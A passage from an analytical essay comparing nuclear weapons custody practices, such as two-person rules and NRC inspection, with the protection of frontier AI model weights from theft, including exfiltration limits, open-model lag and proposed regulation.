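Of these cases, the NSA's secret documents are the most like model weights, because they were bulky, easy to copy and in constant use at many sites. The two-person rule also did worst with these documents, since auditors found it only partly in place three years after the NSA promised it. That record is better evidence of how such a rule would work at an AI company than decades of practice with warheads.

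Some problems recur regardless of what is being protected. Walker, Whitworth, Snowden and the Minot crews all had legitimate access, and no inventory or audit uncovered the spy ring, the NSA theft or the missing warheads. The second person also tends to see less when the object is a file. Anthropic's approver, for example, reads a sentence about what a colleague intends to do, whereas a nuclear technician's partner watches the work as it is done.

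### Four objections to the comparison

*Theft need not remove anything.* *Weights Proliferation* (2026), a short note on a personal research site, argues that the comparison with IAEA safeguards fails because uranium is a physical quantity, whereas anyone can copy weights at no cost. The note is right about inventories, which still balance after a theft, but it goes too far in claiming that weights have no physical form to control. Every copy is on a drive or in a chip's memory, and until the weights leak, a thief has to reach one of those copies. The Navy's two-person integrity protects its keys at that same point.

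Nuclear custodians also guard information. The codes for permissive action links are as easy to copy as any file, and so are the Sigma 14 documents on how to detonate a weapon without authorization. The handling of these secrets is a closer precedent for an AI company than the handling of plutonium.

*A developer cannot undo the theft of a copy.* A government can search for a stolen warhead, and a navy that suspects a leak can issue new keys. A developer has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights, so a control that only reveals a theft afterwards is much less useful for them. Late detection still has some value, because a developer that catches an insider can keep that person away from its next model and warn likely victims.

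*Attackers need not be present.* Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that an attack on one of the highest-risk nuclear sites would probably still require physical access. A hacker might switch off the perimeter sensors, but someone would have to go in. A thief on another continent can take model weights if the network allows it, and two people in the server room would not see the theft.

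This objection is decisive for a data center with a fast, open connection. It is much weaker for an enclave with a low limit on outbound data, because a thief in a hurry has to send someone inside. Two-person rooms therefore add little protection until the company has restricted the network.

Whether a two-person rule is practical depends on how often people need access to the object, which may be far less often than the object is in use. A Minuteman missile has to be ready at all times, but the rule is still practical because people seldom need to open it. Model weights are in constant use, but a company can load a model for its customers thousands of times a year without any employee reading the weights.

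Research is different because people who study or retrain a model may need its weights many times a day. The nearest nuclear counterpart is a plutonium plant, where staff handle the material daily, but such plants rely heavily on inventories. The objection therefore holds for research, and nuclear practice provides little guidance there.

### What engineers can add to a file

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for someone who thinks that companies cannot protect AI systems from skilled state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this view reasonable because attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, but he considers weights a good target for protection. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine a developer's investments in data, algorithms and computing,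 and because a thief can use the resulting model directly.

Engineers can make weights harder to steal than an ordinary file. Encryption is the most valuable measure for stored copies, though it protects a running model less well.

Software can also log every program that reads the file, though the log is useful only if someone checks it in time. The Navy had no record of who had looked at a key card.

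If a company limits outgoing data, the size of the weights slows a thief. Compression shortens that delay, perhaps by more than the company's own engineers would expect. The engineers compress models that have to answer users quickly, so they avoid methods that make the weights slow to unpack. A thief can accept some loss of quality and a file that takes days of computing to restore. Shrinking a two-terabyte file sixteenfold would cut a 200-day delay to less than two weeks.

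Finally, software can block access until a second person approves, which is better than a rule that relies on habit. Minot's crews skipped checks because nothing stopped them, whereas an employee would have to find a way around the system to skip a required approval. The second person may still approve without thinking.

These measures share a weakness because the same administrators may control all of them. The fence, locks, guards and inventory at a nuclear storage site mostly fail for different reasons, but someone with enough control over an AI company's systems might change the key policy, edit the logs, raise the data limit and approve the request.

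If each of the four measures misses one theft in ten and they fail independently, all four will miss only one theft in 10,000. But if one thief in 100 can switch off all four, slightly more than one theft in 100 will succeed, and improving the individual measures will barely change that. The company therefore needs some controls that its administrators cannot reach. The SL5 draft enforces its data limit in hardware for this reason, and IANA gives the keys to its officers' card boxes to people outside the organization.

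### Custody shared between companies

The United States government owns all of its nuclear weapons, while a developer's weights may be in data centers that belong to several other companies. This difference limits the comparison, but the weapons in Europe during the 1950s were also partly held by others. The United States responded by locking the weapons and keeping the codes, much as a developer can encrypt the weights on a partner's machines and keep the key.

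An AI developer has less power over its partners than the American government had over its allies. The government could refuse to send an ally a weapon without a lock. A developer can write security rules into a contract, but it needs the partner's chips to serve its customers and may not be able to leave if the partner breaks the rules.

Official approval of one site can also give the false impression that the others are secure. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that American agencies can use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services. The developers do not have to apply the full set of security controls to their own development systems. A thief could ignore the approved cloud and look for a checkpoint on those systems.

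### When rivals catch up

Weights lose much of their value to a thief once someone else publishes an equally good model, whereas a stolen warhead is just as dangerous after another country builds one. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so they don't need to be guarded against theft.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using a single score that combined results from many benchmarks. The open models lagged by an average of four months. The comparison was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of their scores. When the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

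The lag in cyberattack skills may matter more to the people deciding how closely to guard a model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with its earlier estimate of six to ten months for open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October.

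The true gap between open and closed models may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-model developers do this more. Epoch AI's comparison also leaves out unreleased closed models. This matters for custody because an unreleased model may be the one most worth stealing.

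On these estimates, keeping a model's weights safe for six months to a year after its release would deny a thief most of the head start. The company would have to do the same for each new model, though older models may need less protection than the newest. The estimates also depend on companies continuing to publish strong models. If they stopped, a stolen model would stay valuable for longer.

A delay of several months can help even if everyone eventually gets the capability. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Browser makers who had learned of this ability from a well-guarded closed model could have used the intervening months to deliver their fixes faster.

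Custody can also shorten a developer's lead by slowing its research. For example, a company might be six months ahead of its rivals and stand to lose the whole lead in a theft. If strict rules cut the yearly chance of a theft from 30 percent to 10 percent, they would save an average of 1.2 months of lead a year. But if they also slowed the company's research by a tenth, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year and gain nothing on balance. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do with the model, which is the main argument for strict custody.

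Guarding the weights also does little to stop a rival from learning how to train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model's performance a year later would take about 35% as much computing power. Much of the knowledge behind such gains is in people's heads, documents and conversations, and a thief who obtained it might save years of work. A rival can also pay to use another company's model and train its own on the answers.

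Protecting weights is still worthwhile, partly because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A stolen model might therefore help a rival even after better models have appeared.

### Owners, inspectors and penalties

The U.S. government owns its nuclear weapons, writes the rules for guarding them, and can dismiss officers who neglect those rules, as it did after the Minot flight. An AI company owns its weights and largely decides how to guard them. Commercial nuclear plants are a fairer comparison because their operators answer to the NRC and are often private companies.

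Mitch and colleagues studied the rules for nuclear power reactors, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records and other American industries. They found that an effective system needs a body with the authority and staff to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

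The NRC has all four. Nuclear operators must report events that could endanger a site's security, and the agency sends more inspectors to sites with repeated or serious problems. It publishes its enforcement actions and can suspend or revoke the license a nuclear plant needs to operate.

Independent verification seems to be the easiest part to transfer to AI companies, and the evidence for it is strong. The health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess how well they protected electronic records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found lapses such as missing multifactor authentication. It now requires outside assessments of many contractors. Even the NSA reported completing security work that its auditors judged ineffective, so an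 AI company's own account of its controls deserves caution.

Inspectors would have an advantage with AI companies because there are few frontier developers. More than a million organizations handle health records under federal rules, and the office that enforces those rules once had only 60 investigators. A small team could visit every frontier developer, though it would need people who understood the systems well enough to recognize a gap.

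Enforcement is harder to transfer. Mitch and colleagues described the AI industry as largely unregulated, so there was no obvious license for a regulator to take away. They outlined a possible law with fines, public disclosure and, for the worst violations, a temporary halt to training or deployment. The fine for a critical violation might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million for each day the violation continued, with total fines capped at 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach that cap after 78 days. It might accept a $400 million fine to finish a model before a competitor, but it could not avoid a halt to training by paying.

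The same proposal includes broad goals, such as preventing skilled state attackers from taking weights. An inspector would have trouble confirming that a company had met such a goal. A plutonium plant can measure its losses, while a company that knows of no theft may have missed one. Government teams would therefore have to attempt thefts themselves. The proposal provides for government penetration tests, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

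Voluntary rules would be easier to introduce but harder to enforce. Mitch and colleagues also outline an industry body that certifies its members and security conditions for selling AI to the government. A company could avoid the first by not joining and the second by giving up government work. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress authorized penalties. Laws can also lapse, as the authority for the chemical industry's security rules did in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce those rules.

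The RAND team could not determine which system produces the best security, because companies publish too little about how well their protections work. Their study is therefore a better guide to what makes companies comply than to whether compliance prevents theft. It also contains little about two-person rules, because it compares ways of enforcing standards rather than individual controls.

Case Lackner and Kara write about how criminals or terrorists might use AI to attack nuclear sites, and do not propose nuclear custody as a model for weights. Drawing on two meetings in 2025 between AI companies and nuclear security experts, they conclude that each group needs the other's knowledge to judge the risks. They recommend regular informal talks, which would suit weight custody too, because few people understand both guarded facilities and frontier models.

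They assign much of the responsibility for preventing these attacks to the nuclear side. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the meetings, so this conclusion is convenient for the sponsor. But their reasoning is sound, at least for open-weight models, because a nuclear site cannot rely on a model's safeguards when an attacker can download the model and disable them.

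Case Lackner and Kara also warn that a static checklist will not protect nuclear sites from attackers whose AI tools keep improving. They expect attackers to use AI to recruit insiders and falsify data, and either method could also work against an AI company. A fixed procedure suits work on a warhead because the weapon changes little from year to year. An AI developer's software, its chips and the number of copies of the weights can change within a few months, so a regulator would have to revise its custody rules much more often than the nuclear agencies do.
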